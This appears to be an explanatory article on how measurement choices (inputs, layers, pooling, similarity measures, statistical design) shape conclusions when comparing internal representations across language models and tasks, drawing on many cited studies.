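# Comparing internal representations across language models and tasks: how measurement choices affect the conclusions

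## What is compared, and why the score depends on the method

A language model represents the text it processes as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers compare these vectors to find out whether they are organised in the same way across two layers, models or tasks. The result is usually a single score, often between 0 and 1. This score depends on the researchers' measurement choices as well as on the models, and some of those choices are enough to change the conclusion.

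### From a text to a table of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. For example, attention can make the vector for "bank" reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence.

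A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds it on, which is where, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, the term "residual stream" comes from. The residual stream is the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, and the hidden state is the value of that vector after a given layer. For a token with embedding e, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

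h(ℓ) = e + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ)

where u(k) is whatever layer k added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of this vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

A text of twenty tokens therefore has twenty hidden states at every layer. Two models may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their hidden states do not pair off. Most comparisons get around this by reducing each text to one vector per layer, either by averaging over the tokens or by keeping only the last one. (In a model that generates text from left to right, the last token is the only one whose hidden state can depend on the whole text.)

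Stacking those vectors gives a representation matrix for one layer of one model, with one row per input and one column per dimension. Running 1,000 sentences through a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions produces 33 matrices, counting the embeddings as layer 0, each with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity measure as a function that takes two of these matrices and returns a number. Both matrices must come from the same inputs, but they can have different numbers of columns.

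### The correspondence problem

The rows of two such matrices match, since row 12 is the same sentence in both, but the columns do not. One model may have 2,048 columns and the other 8,192, and even at equal width there is no reason for column 300 to mean the same thing in both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) study directions in the hidden state that track truthfulness or sentiment, and in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* they point out that a direction found in model A therefore cannot simply be used in model B. The scales can also differ greatly. The average variance per dimension, among texts with the same label, was about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model.

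Matching the columns one by one would not help, because two models' hidden states can differ by more than the order of their columns. Each layer reads from the residual stream, and adds its output to it, through weight matrices. Rotating the whole stream and rotating those matrices to compensate changes the numbers in the hidden states but not the model's behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a 200-million-parameter model after replacing its normalisation step with one that rotation does not affect. The model's prediction error barely changed, and by much less than it does when a model is retrained from a different random seed.

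In practice the columns are not fully interchangeable. In the same experiments, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 columns at a typical layer were outlier dimensions, meaning that they sometimes held values far larger than the rest. The tentative explanation is that the training algorithm, Adam, rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but spreads the outliers over all the columns, so a measure that works column by column will give a different score.

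In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem with a method from neuroscience, where nobody knows which neuron in one brain matches which neuron in another. They measure how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then compare the two sets of pairwise similarities rather than comparing columns across models. A thousand inputs give a 1,000 by 1,000 table whatever the model's width, so the two tables can always be compared entry by entry. *Representational geometry*, an article on comparing brain regions with each other and with computational models, calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

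Two invented models show how it works. Model A has two dimensions and model B has three.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The cat slept. | (4, 0) | (0, 4, 40) |
| The dog slept. | (4, 1) | (−1, 4, 40) |
| Interest rates rose. | (0, 3) | (−3, 0, 40) |

The distances between sentences are the same in both models, even though the columns have nothing obvious in common. The cat sentence is 1 from the dog sentence and 5 from the interest rate sentence, and the dog sentence is about 4.5 from the interest rate sentence. The distances match because model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, with an extra column that is always 40.

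### Invariance and anisotropy

A measure that compares those distances gives the two models a perfect score. It is invariant to rotation and to shifting all the points together, meaning that neither change affects the score. Every measure has some invariances, which determine the differences it ignores.

Kornblith and colleagues prefer a measure that ignores only rotation and uniform scaling. Another view is that a measure should ignore every reversible linear change, including stretching and shearing, because the next layer of the network could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues argue against this because training is sensitive to such changes, and because the relative size of different directions is consistent between networks trained separately, so it looks like information worth keeping. They also prove that once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure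 that ignores all these changes gives the same score to every representation whose rows are linearly independent. Having more dimensions than inputs is ordinary, as with 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions.

The constant 40 in model B also affects cosine similarity, which many studies use to compare vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The cat sentence and the interest-rate sentence have a cosine of 0 in model A but 0.99 in model B, because the shared 40 is much larger than the other values. This is anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to share one direction, so that even unrelated inputs look alike.

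Real models resemble model B. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) took random pairs of hidden states from 21 models and found average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers they examined most closely. This background level varies between model families. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models, and subtracts each model's background before making comparisons. Without that step, a cosine of 0.93 might indicate a close match in one model but be no higher than the background in another.

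Subtracting the average vector removes the 40 from model B completely. In real models it removes much of the effect but probably doesn't solve the whole problem, because the remaining variation can be very lopsided. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions out of thousands carried 98% of the variance. The two model families with the most extreme readings in their study were also the best at carrying skills from English to other languages, so these patterns are not a defect in the model.

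### Layers, models and tasks

People make three kinds of comparison with these matrices, and the correspondence problem does not affect them equally.

Layers within one model are the easiest to compare because they all add to the same stream, and so share their columns, and because the inputs are the same. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, follow fixed sets of examples from the first layer to the last to see where a model reorganises them and where it leaves them mostly alone. This can guide pruning, the removal of layers that seem to contribute little so that the model runs faster. It can also help in choosing between models for a job when no labelled test data exist, because the amount of change across the layers gives some indication of which model will do well.

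Comparing different models raises the full correspondence problem, but *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons to do it, including detecting when one company has reused another's model without permission and judging whether a finding about one model is likely to hold for others. Such comparisons can also address a more theoretical question, whether models converge on a common representation as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) and a reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), disagree about what exactly is shared.

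Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether interpretability tools built for one model work in another, using 110 ordered pairs of models. One of their tools was a refusal direction, a vector that makes a model decline requests when added to its residual stream. They fitted a linear map from the first model's hidden states to the second's, sent the direction through the map, and measured how much of the second model's own refusal effect it reproduced. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the direction reproduced 54% of the effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels, raised this to 102%, while a map fitted only on grade-school mathematics problems gave 2%. Random directions had almost no effect. The two models do correspond, but how well they appear to correspond depends heavily on the texts used to fit the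 map.

The score also depends on how the representation is used. Sadeghi and Becker transferred two kinds of direction between models: probes, which detect a concept, and steering directions, which push the model towards it. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. The steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although most pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds fixed in advance.

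Comparing tasks within one model poses the opposite problem. The columns match but the rows do not, because a translation exercise and a logic puzzle have no inputs in common. One solution is to use each row to represent a whole task. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) does this for reasoning models. It averages the hidden states from eight sets of examples of each task, subtracts the mean over all tasks, and checks at every layer whether tasks of the same type lie closer together than tasks of different types. The alternative is to compute a quantity for each task separately, such as how fast the representation changes from layer to layer, and compare the resulting curves.

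### The choices, in order

Whatever the comparison, the person making it has to settle roughly the same things in the same order.

1. Models and tasks. The unit of measurement is the model-task pair, one model run on the fixed inputs of one task. Among the 7-billion-parameter models that Klabunde and colleagues compared, GPT-J scored much like the others on commonsense questions and stood out as different on programming problems, when the measure was orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them.

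2. Inputs. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found an average agreement of 0.48 between models over a varied set of sentences. Among sentences that all shared one grammatical form it was 0.33, by the same measure.

3. Extraction. This covers the prompt around the text, the layer and the numerical precision. Sadeghi and Becker work a little before the middle of each model, Wu and Khosla mostly at the second-to-last layer, so their results describe different matrices even where the model families overlap.

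4. Pooling, the reduction of many tokens to one vector. These two studies differ here too: the first keeps the last token and the second averages.

5. The measure. Falcon, another of the 7-billion-parameter models, looked unusual on the commonsense questions by two of four measures and unremarkable by the other two, although all four had the same invariances.

6. The chance level, or null baseline: the score that two unrelated representations would get. It is often well above zero. For several common measures, Gröger and colleagues show that it rises with the width of the model when the number of inputs stays the same.

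7. Interpretation. A high score means that two representations have similar geometry on these inputs. It does not settle whether the models behave alike, and a low score does not settle that they behave differently, since similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations.

Most of the methodological literature is about the fifth item. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) objects that a measure's invariances apply only once the table of pairwise similarities exists, so no choice of measure can repair an earlier decision. This seems right, and it is a reason to spend more effort on the first four items than they usually get. The measure still matters a good deal. Holmström and colleagues compared two measures on the same token-level hidden states of XGLM, a model trained on 30 languages. They found almost no sharing between languages when they counted the tokens that fit another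 language's cluster better than their own, but about as much sharing as in the multilingual model BLOOM when they looked for other languages among each token's nearest neighbours.

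## Running every model on the same tasks

The safest way to choose models and tasks is to run every model on every task. The researcher fixes a set of examples for each task, passes the same examples through every model, and keeps one vector per example at each layer. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Jiang and colleagues use one with 31 models and 30 tasks, which makes 930 model-task pairs.

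The examples must also stay the same across layers, because otherwise a jump between layers 10 and 11 could come from a change of examples.

### Three meanings of "task"

In a crossed design, a task is a set of inputs. A retrieval task supplies search queries and documents, and a classification task might supply customers' questions to a bank. The model doesn't have to retrieve or classify anything, since the researcher only records the hidden states as the model processes the text. A difference between "retrieval" and "classification" is therefore a difference between two collections of text, which may differ in length, style and subject.

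"Task" can also mean an instruction in the prompt. One experiment in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, the same 1,000 photographs under different prompts. The model's hidden states separated along whichever attribute the prompt asked about, and did so more in deeper layers. The same instruction can also take different forms. For example, a user can ask for a country's capital in words, or list a few countries with their capitals and leave the last capital blank. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that these two prompts mostly engage different attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer.

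Finally, "task" can mean what a model was trained to do. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on seven geometric tasks about the same 5,075 city coordinates. Different tasks produced clearly different geometries, but training on several tasks at once made the geometries more similar, even when two models had no training task in common. A training task is part of the model, so in a crossed design it counts as a difference between models. Researchers choose an instruction separately, and they should either use the same one for every model and input set or run every input set under every instruction.

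### What goes wrong without a shared panel

A score for three invented models could be the share of each example's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next, averaged over the layers.

| | Retrieval | Classification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Suppose model A scores 0.05 higher than model B on both retrieval and classification, and both models score 0.20 higher on classification than on retrieval. If one group measures only A on retrieval and gets 0.65, and another measures only B on classification and gets 0.80, a reader who compares the two studies will conclude that B leads by 0.15. This gap is the difference between the tasks (0.20) minus A's lead (0.05), so collecting more examples would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

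Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that differences between tasks cancel out of a comparison only if the models are tested on the same tasks, weighted the same way. Existing collections of results often don't meet this condition. On a public leaderboard of AI agents that the paper analyses, only nine of the 54 models had run on all nine benchmarks. One can restrict such a comparison to the models and tasks that overlap, or fit a statistical model to fill the gaps. Filling the gaps works only to the extent that shared models and tasks connect the rest of the results.

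Model C has the same average as model A, but it is 0.15 ahead on retrieval and 0.15 behind on classification. This is an interaction, meaning that the difference between the models depends on the task. The average doesn't show this, and it also depends on which tasks are in the panel. Adding a second retrieval task with the same scores as the first would put C's average ahead of A's, 0.77 to 0.72.

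Interactions this large do occur. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) ranked ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. For one pair of tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and a model's rank differed by up to five places. Tasks with similar content tended to produce similar rankings, but the correlation was only 0.52. These rankings used test scores, but hidden states also show interactions between model and task. In Jiang and colleagues' panel, the tasks outside classification and retrieval had the least movement between layers in one class of models and the most in another.

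A crossed design lets us estimate interactions, though it doesn't remove them. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) does this for search models with a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effects of interest from variation due to sampling. The regression has a term for each search model, each level of the factor under study, and each combination of the two. It also has one term per query, shared by all the search models, so that a query that is hard for all of them doesn't count as a difference between them.

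### Sixteen models, 120 pairs

Many comparisons produce one similarity score for each pair of models. Sixteen models make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, but the 120 scores are not independent. Each model appears in 15 pairs, so one unusual model shifts 15 scores at once.

The cost is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the similarity of models i and j is

s(i, j) = m + a(i) + a(j) + e(i, j)

where m is the overall average, a(i) is how much model i tends to resemble other models in general, and e(i, j) is specific to the pair. With N independent models, the average over all pairs has variance

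4 Var(a) / N + 2 Var(e) / (N(N − 1))

The error from the pair-specific term e shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the error from the model-specific term a shrinks only as the number of models grows. If a and e both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true standard error of the mean score for sixteen models is about 0.025. Treating the 120 pairwise scores as independent underestimates it at about 0.008.

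In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) simulated data in which pairs that share a member have correlated errors. Standard errors that ignored this correlation were far too small. The paper's correction adds a term for every two pairs that share a member. It becomes reliable at around 50 to 100 units, which is more models than most panels have.

Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they correlate every pair of participants. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* handles it using a mixed-effects model with a separate random effect for each participant in a pair. *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity* takes the same approach with 22 participants, about the size of a language model panel, who form 231 pairs. A Mantel test is a simpler option for correlating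 two tables of pairwise scores. It shuffles the labels of the units, so that all the pairs involving one unit move together.

Wu and Khosla compare 16 models and draw error bars of one standard error over pairs, which are probably too narrow for claims about language models in general. A large effect, such as the fall in agreement from 0.43 to 0.18 when the two models read sentences that differ in negation, would very likely still be clear with wider bars, but a difference as small as 0.50 versus 0.48 might not be.

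Since the same pairs appear in both conditions, a more precise analysis would first take the difference within each pair and then account for the fact that some pairs share models.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports 276 pairs for 23 models, but 23 models make only 253 pairs of different models. The other 23 evidently match each model with itself, and those score 1 by definition.

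### Models from the same family

Sixteen may still be too high a count, because models are often related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Six were trained from scratch and the rest were fine-tuned versions of those six, so the 21 models form six independent groups.

Models that share a base model can give nearly identical measurements. Jiang and colleagues built their decoder class from 12 embedding models, eight of which share the base model Mistral-7B. In all eight, the path of the representation through the layers bends most sharply at a relative depth of 0.867 or 0.868, and in Mistral-7B itself at 0.856. Because these values are so similar, the eight models provide closer to one independent observation than eight for this measurement.

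The standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number of observations and r is the average correlation between them. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models judged the same software packages with a correlation of about 0.52, which made them equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. A comparison of hidden states needs its own estimate of r, because this one was measured on the models' judgments.

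Comparisons can account for model families in several ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) leaves out same-family pairs when it tests whether more capable models are more alike. Linguists studying language families often keep all the data and model the relationship between languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model with one component shared by a whole family and another for each language. When there are only a few families, a rougher check is to drop one family at a time, along with every pair that includes it, and see whether the result holds. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (2026) develops a formal method of this kind, which deletes each unit together with its neighbours.

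### What to resample

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and measuring how much the result varies. What to resample depends on the claim.

| Resample | Hold fixed | The claim then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs within each task | Models and tasks | These models on these tasks, with other examples |
| Whole tasks | Models | These models on other tasks of the same kind |
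| Models or families | Tasks and inputs | Other models of the same kind, on these inputs |
| Models and tasks | Neither | Other models on other tasks |

To test whether Llama is closer to Qwen than to Mistral on medical abstracts, researchers only need to resample the abstracts. A claim that larger models are more alike is about models in general, so they need to treat models or model families as the unit of analysis.

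The choice of what to resample can greatly change the measured correlation between models' scores. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that the overall scores of models in one family had a correlation of 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Ignoring a source of variation can be worse than having little data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) simulated two models that matched brain data equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on a smaller sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed for differences between subjects but not between stimuli should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but with 40 subjects they found one 60% of the time. The rate rose as subjects were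 added, because the extra subjects reduced the estimated uncertainty without making the stimuli more representative. By the same logic, adding models to a comparison can't make up for a narrow set of inputs.

Resampling subjects and stimuli together has the opposite fault, since it counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three bootstraps:

V = 2(V_subjects + V_stimuli) − V_both

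The bootstrap was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. With models in place of subjects, a panel of 16 is slightly below that minimum. A bootstrap also draws some inputs twice, and the distance from an input to its own copy is zero in every model, so those entries must be removed before the comparison. Pairs made up of a model and its own copy must be removed too.

### What a shared panel leaves open

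Researchers can run two models on identical texts and still measure them differently. Jiang and colleagues use each model's recommended pooling rule where there is one. This reflects how people use the models, but a measured difference between two models may then come partly from their pooling rules. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have a similar effect. Averaging over tokens means averaging over different pieces of text in each model, and a length limit can cut the same document at different points.

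Some models will have been trained on the texts used in public tasks and others won't, so part of any difference between the models may come from familiarity with the texts. Adding some texts written after all the models were released is a reasonable check.

A large panel can also contain very few models of one class. Jiang and colleagues include only six base language models (models without further training for search or similarity), and two are versions of GPT-2. The relative depth of the sharpest bend ranges from 0.38 to 0.92 among the six. Running them on 30 tasks gives 180 model-task pairs, but the sample for a claim about base models in general is still only six models.

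### The case for varying the design

A fixed panel can also repeat the same error across studies. If every study uses the same public English tasks and the same protocol, the results will agree with one another whether or not they would hold elsewhere. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) raises the possibility that the apparent convergence of models may be an artefact of the datasets researchers commonly use. The study compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Similarities between models on one dataset correlated with those on another at 0.76 on average, so a single dataset predicts the results on others fairly well but misses a good deal of the variation.

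Hardy and colleagues' work on agents shows why more of the same doesn't help. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, and some models suit some scaffolds better. The reliability of a ranking of models is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(ts))

for t tasks and s scaffolds, where each V is a variance. More tasks shrink every unwanted term except the one for scaffolds. If that variance is as large as the variance between models, a study with one scaffold can never get above 0.5, while two scaffolds raise the limit to 0.67. In their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75.

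Hidden-state comparisons have no scaffolds, but the extraction protocol plays much the same role because a single protocol may suit some models better than others. It seems sensible to run every model on every task, then repeat part of that panel with a second prompt, pooling rule or source of texts. This may well be more useful than doubling the number of tasks. Each repeat has to include the same models, or the problem with models A and B returns.

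## Choosing the inputs

Before building a representation matrix, a researcher decides which inputs to include (admission) and how to combine them into rows (grouping). For example, someone comparing models on customers' questions might drop every question under five words, then average the vectors of all questions about the same product. Many studies of language models give each sentence its own row, so only admission applies to them. Grouping is also needed when each row stands for a word, a topic or a whole task.

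No choice of measure can undo the effects of how inputs are chosen and grouped. For two representation matrices X and Y with one row per input, a measure s that ignores rotation satisfies s(XQ, Y) = s(X, Y), where the rotation matrix Q acts on the columns. Choosing and grouping inputs change the rows instead. Both multiply X and Y on the left by a matrix P that selects or averages rows, and the usual invariances don't guarantee that s(PX, PY) equals s(X, Y).

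### Vowels as an outside reference

Varying the inputs can show that a conclusion changes, but not which version is right. Judging that requires knowing how the inputs should be arranged relative to each other. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski take this arrangement from the acoustics of vowels. Phoneticians place each vowel on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which roughly follow the tongue's height and how far back it sits. Standard signal processing recovers both resonances from a recording without using any of the models under test.

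The study tested 27 representations on recordings in 15 languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories. Eight representations came from pre-trained speech and audio models, four from neural networks that compress audio, and four from fixed signal-processing features. The rest were controls: nine untrained networks, and an image model run in two ways on pictures of the sound. Each row was a vowel category, averaged over many recorded instances. The study scored each representation with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise distances. Here, one table came from the representation and the other from the acoustic plane.

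The median score was 0.90 for the pre-trained models, 0.85 for spectral features (simple descriptions of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies) and 0.50 for the untrained networks. The effect of interest is the difference between the pre-trained models and the spectral features.

### Which categories, and how many

Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English categories at each of several sizes. For every subset, they computed the gap between the pre-trained model HuBERT Large and one set of spectral features.

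| Categories compared | Mean gap | Standard deviation between subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

Two researchers who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the mean gap of 0.0545. Increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 changed the mean gap by about 0.005, which is within its standard error.

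The paper concludes that the number of categories has no effect. This is true of the average gap, but a real study uses only one set, and the last column shows that the number matters a good deal for how far one set can stray. With five categories the standard deviation is more than twice the gap, and with 20 it is less than half. (Some of this decline is automatic, since any two sets of 20 categories out of 28 share at least 12.)

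Random subsets might include some that no phonetician would choose. Excluding subsets that were not spread over the vowel plane about as widely as real vowel systems reduced the standard deviation at five categories from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the gap. Four statistics describing how well a set covers the plane explained only about 10% of the variance in the gap. A reader told that a study used "twelve well-spread categories" can therefore infer very little about which result to expect.

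### Common and differential shifts

Researchers often merge categories because the finer distinctions seem unreliable. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores by 0.077 on average. If every representation had gained the same amount, the comparisons between them would not have changed.

Khaous and Wisniewski therefore split any such change into a common effect and a differential effect. If d(i) is the change in representation i's score, the common effect is the mean of d(i) over all representations, and the differential effect is its variance. Only the differential effect can alter a gap or a ranking. It is an interaction like the one between model and task in the previous section, with the researcher's choice in place of the task.

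Merging vowels into coarser categories raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.123 and those of the six strongest by 0.028, so the gap between a strong pre-trained model and its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Coarse categories make weak models look better than they are, presumably because even a poor representation can tell very different vowels apart.

Rules for which inputs to include can have the same effect. Phoneticians usually discard very short vowels, whose resonances are hard to measure, but the cut-off varies between studies. The paper tried cut-offs from 0 to 100 milliseconds on eight of the representations. About half of the effect of changing the cut-off differed between representations. In Polish, the only language where spectral features beat the pre-trained model, changing the cut-off shrank the gap between the two from −0.047 to −0.002,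 almost eliminating the exception.

Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that they could spot a harmful cut-off without rerunning the comparison by checking how far the mix of vowels among the discarded sounds differed from the mix among those kept. They expected the cut-off to do the most harm in Russian, where unstressed vowels are heavily reduced. Russian did lose the most sounds and had the most distorted mix, but its differential effect was only the fourth largest of the 15. Across languages, the correlation between the distortion and the differential effect was 0.12, too weak to be useful.

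### Rankings survive better than gaps

The choice of inputs matters less when a study only needs to rank models. Rankings of all 27 representations based on two random sets of 14 English categories had an average correlation of 0.93. The average fell to 0.84 when the untrained networks and the image model were excluded.

With five categories, the rankings were inconsistent across sets. The correlation was 0.54 for all 27 representations and 0.31 without the controls, and a quarter of the pairs of sets gave less than 0.06. Five categories have only ten distances between them, so a rank correlation can take only a limited number of values, and four models tied exactly. This happens in practice, since Spanish has five vowel categories in this corpus. It can also happen in language-model studies when each row represents a whole task and there are few tasks.

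Rankings of languages by how well the models represent them were less stable than rankings of models. Changing the duration cut-off or the distance formula gave language rankings that correlated with the original ones at between 0.43 and 0.79.

### Do inputs matter more than the measure?

According to the paper's subtitle, what you compare matters more than how you compare it. The evidence supports this fairly well for the size of a gap. Khaous and Wisniewski compared RSA with orthogonal Procrustes and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of inner products and gives a score from 0 to 1. To put the measures on one scale, they divided each gap by the distance between the untrained networks' score and a perfect score. The gap between pre-trained models and spectral features was 9.4% under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes. Moving from a set of 14 categories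 at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th shifted the RSA gap by 10.7%, which is more than the gap itself.

Measurement choices mostly did not affect the rankings. The three measures ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but much of this agreement came from the distance between the trained models and the controls. Without the controls, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91. On English alone, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64, lower than the 0.84 between two different sets of 14 categories. Changing the categories altered the order more than changing the measure only when there were very few categories.

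The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the measure. RSA can use different distance formulas, and switching formulas changed the gap by 7.2%, though with a wide margin of error. The composition and merging results come from English only, and nobody has repeated them on text.

The most important limit for language models is that these large effects of composition arise when each row is an average over a category. In a further preplanned test without this averaging, the variation between draws was negligible. If a study uses one row per sentence, its results probably depend little on which thousand sentences are drawn at random from a given pool, but the researchers still have to choose the pool.

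### Broad and narrow input sets

The choice of input problems can reverse a conclusion about how similar language models are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.90 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.83 on problems that at least ten solved, so the models looked more alike on the problems that most of them failed. On the grade-school mathematics problems alone, the pattern reversed, with an average of 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones.

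*Dogs aren’t Cars*, a workshop paper on vision models, explains one way in which a broad input set can raise the score. Suppose the images fall into categories such as dogs, cars and furniture. Each image's vector is then the average for its category plus a deviation, so the representation matrix is

X = M + W

where M holds the category averages and W the deviations. CKA first centres the data by subtracting the overall mean. If the categories are very different, M dominates the centred table of inner products, and any competent classifier will have a similar M. The paper concludes that CKA on such images mostly measures shared competence at the task.

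Suppose, as an idealised case, that two models' category averages match perfectly but their variations within categories are unrelated. If the category averages account for 90% of the sum of squared entries in each model's centred table, the models' CKA is 0.9. If all the images come from a single category, every row has the same category average, so centring removes it and the CKA is 0.

The supporting evidence comes from a 2026 Re-Align workshop competition to find 1,000 images that would make a fixed collection of vision models disagree as much as possible. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only dogs and their wild relatives and brought the average CKA down to 0.446. But it also searched a pool of 6,250 such images for those that caused the most disagreement, and it gives no score for images picked at random from that subject. A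 rival entry, *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection*, reached 0.455 by selecting for disagreement from two general image collections, so a narrow subject is not the only way to get a low score. Restricting the images to dogs also leaves some category structure, because the set covers 118 breeds and image classifiers commonly learn to tell breeds apart.

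High similarity on a broad set may reflect agreement on coarse distinctions that nearly every model gets right, however well it does on finer ones. If it reflected "shared competence" instead, models with similar representations on a broad set should also have similar accuracy there. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found only a weak link between the two on ImageNet, a collection of everyday images in 1,000 categories, but a strong one on collections limited to a single domain.

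Selecting inputs can also raise scores. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) kept only the images on which vision models agreed with one another, and the measured agreement between vision models and language models nearly doubled.

The number of inputs matters for measures based on nearest neighbours, although it hardly changed the average gap for vowels. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the share of inputs with the same nearest neighbour in a vision model and a language model fell by a factor of 50 as the pool of inputs grew. Between models of the same type of data, it fell by at most a factor of two. In a small pool, an input can have the same nearest neighbour in two models just because only one other input belongs to the same broad category.

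Some findings hold across very different texts. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* measured similarity on encyclopedia articles, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. The scores from the encyclopedia articles agreed relatively poorly with those from one of the mathematics sets, but all four sets led to the conclusion that more similar models cooperate better in games.

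### Older warnings about misleading scores

Researchers comparing brains with neural networks found earlier that similarity scores can depend on the choice of inputs. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier normally and another on images where the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. They placed the pixels close together for categories that the normal network represented as similar. The second network learned to use only the pixel and performed near chance without it. Its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks when the test images included the pixel, but low when they didn't.

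The same manipulation worked with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch planted in each image matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a normally trained network did. Ordinary data don't contain planted patches, but related features often vary together. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a model that uses shape and one that uses texture can produce similar tables of distances.

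Untrained networks can also preserve similarities among their inputs, which can make their representations look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of almost 1 between untrained networks and proposes correcting for input similarity. Usama and Chang saw something similar in language models. In one test, untrained pairs had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for trained pairs.

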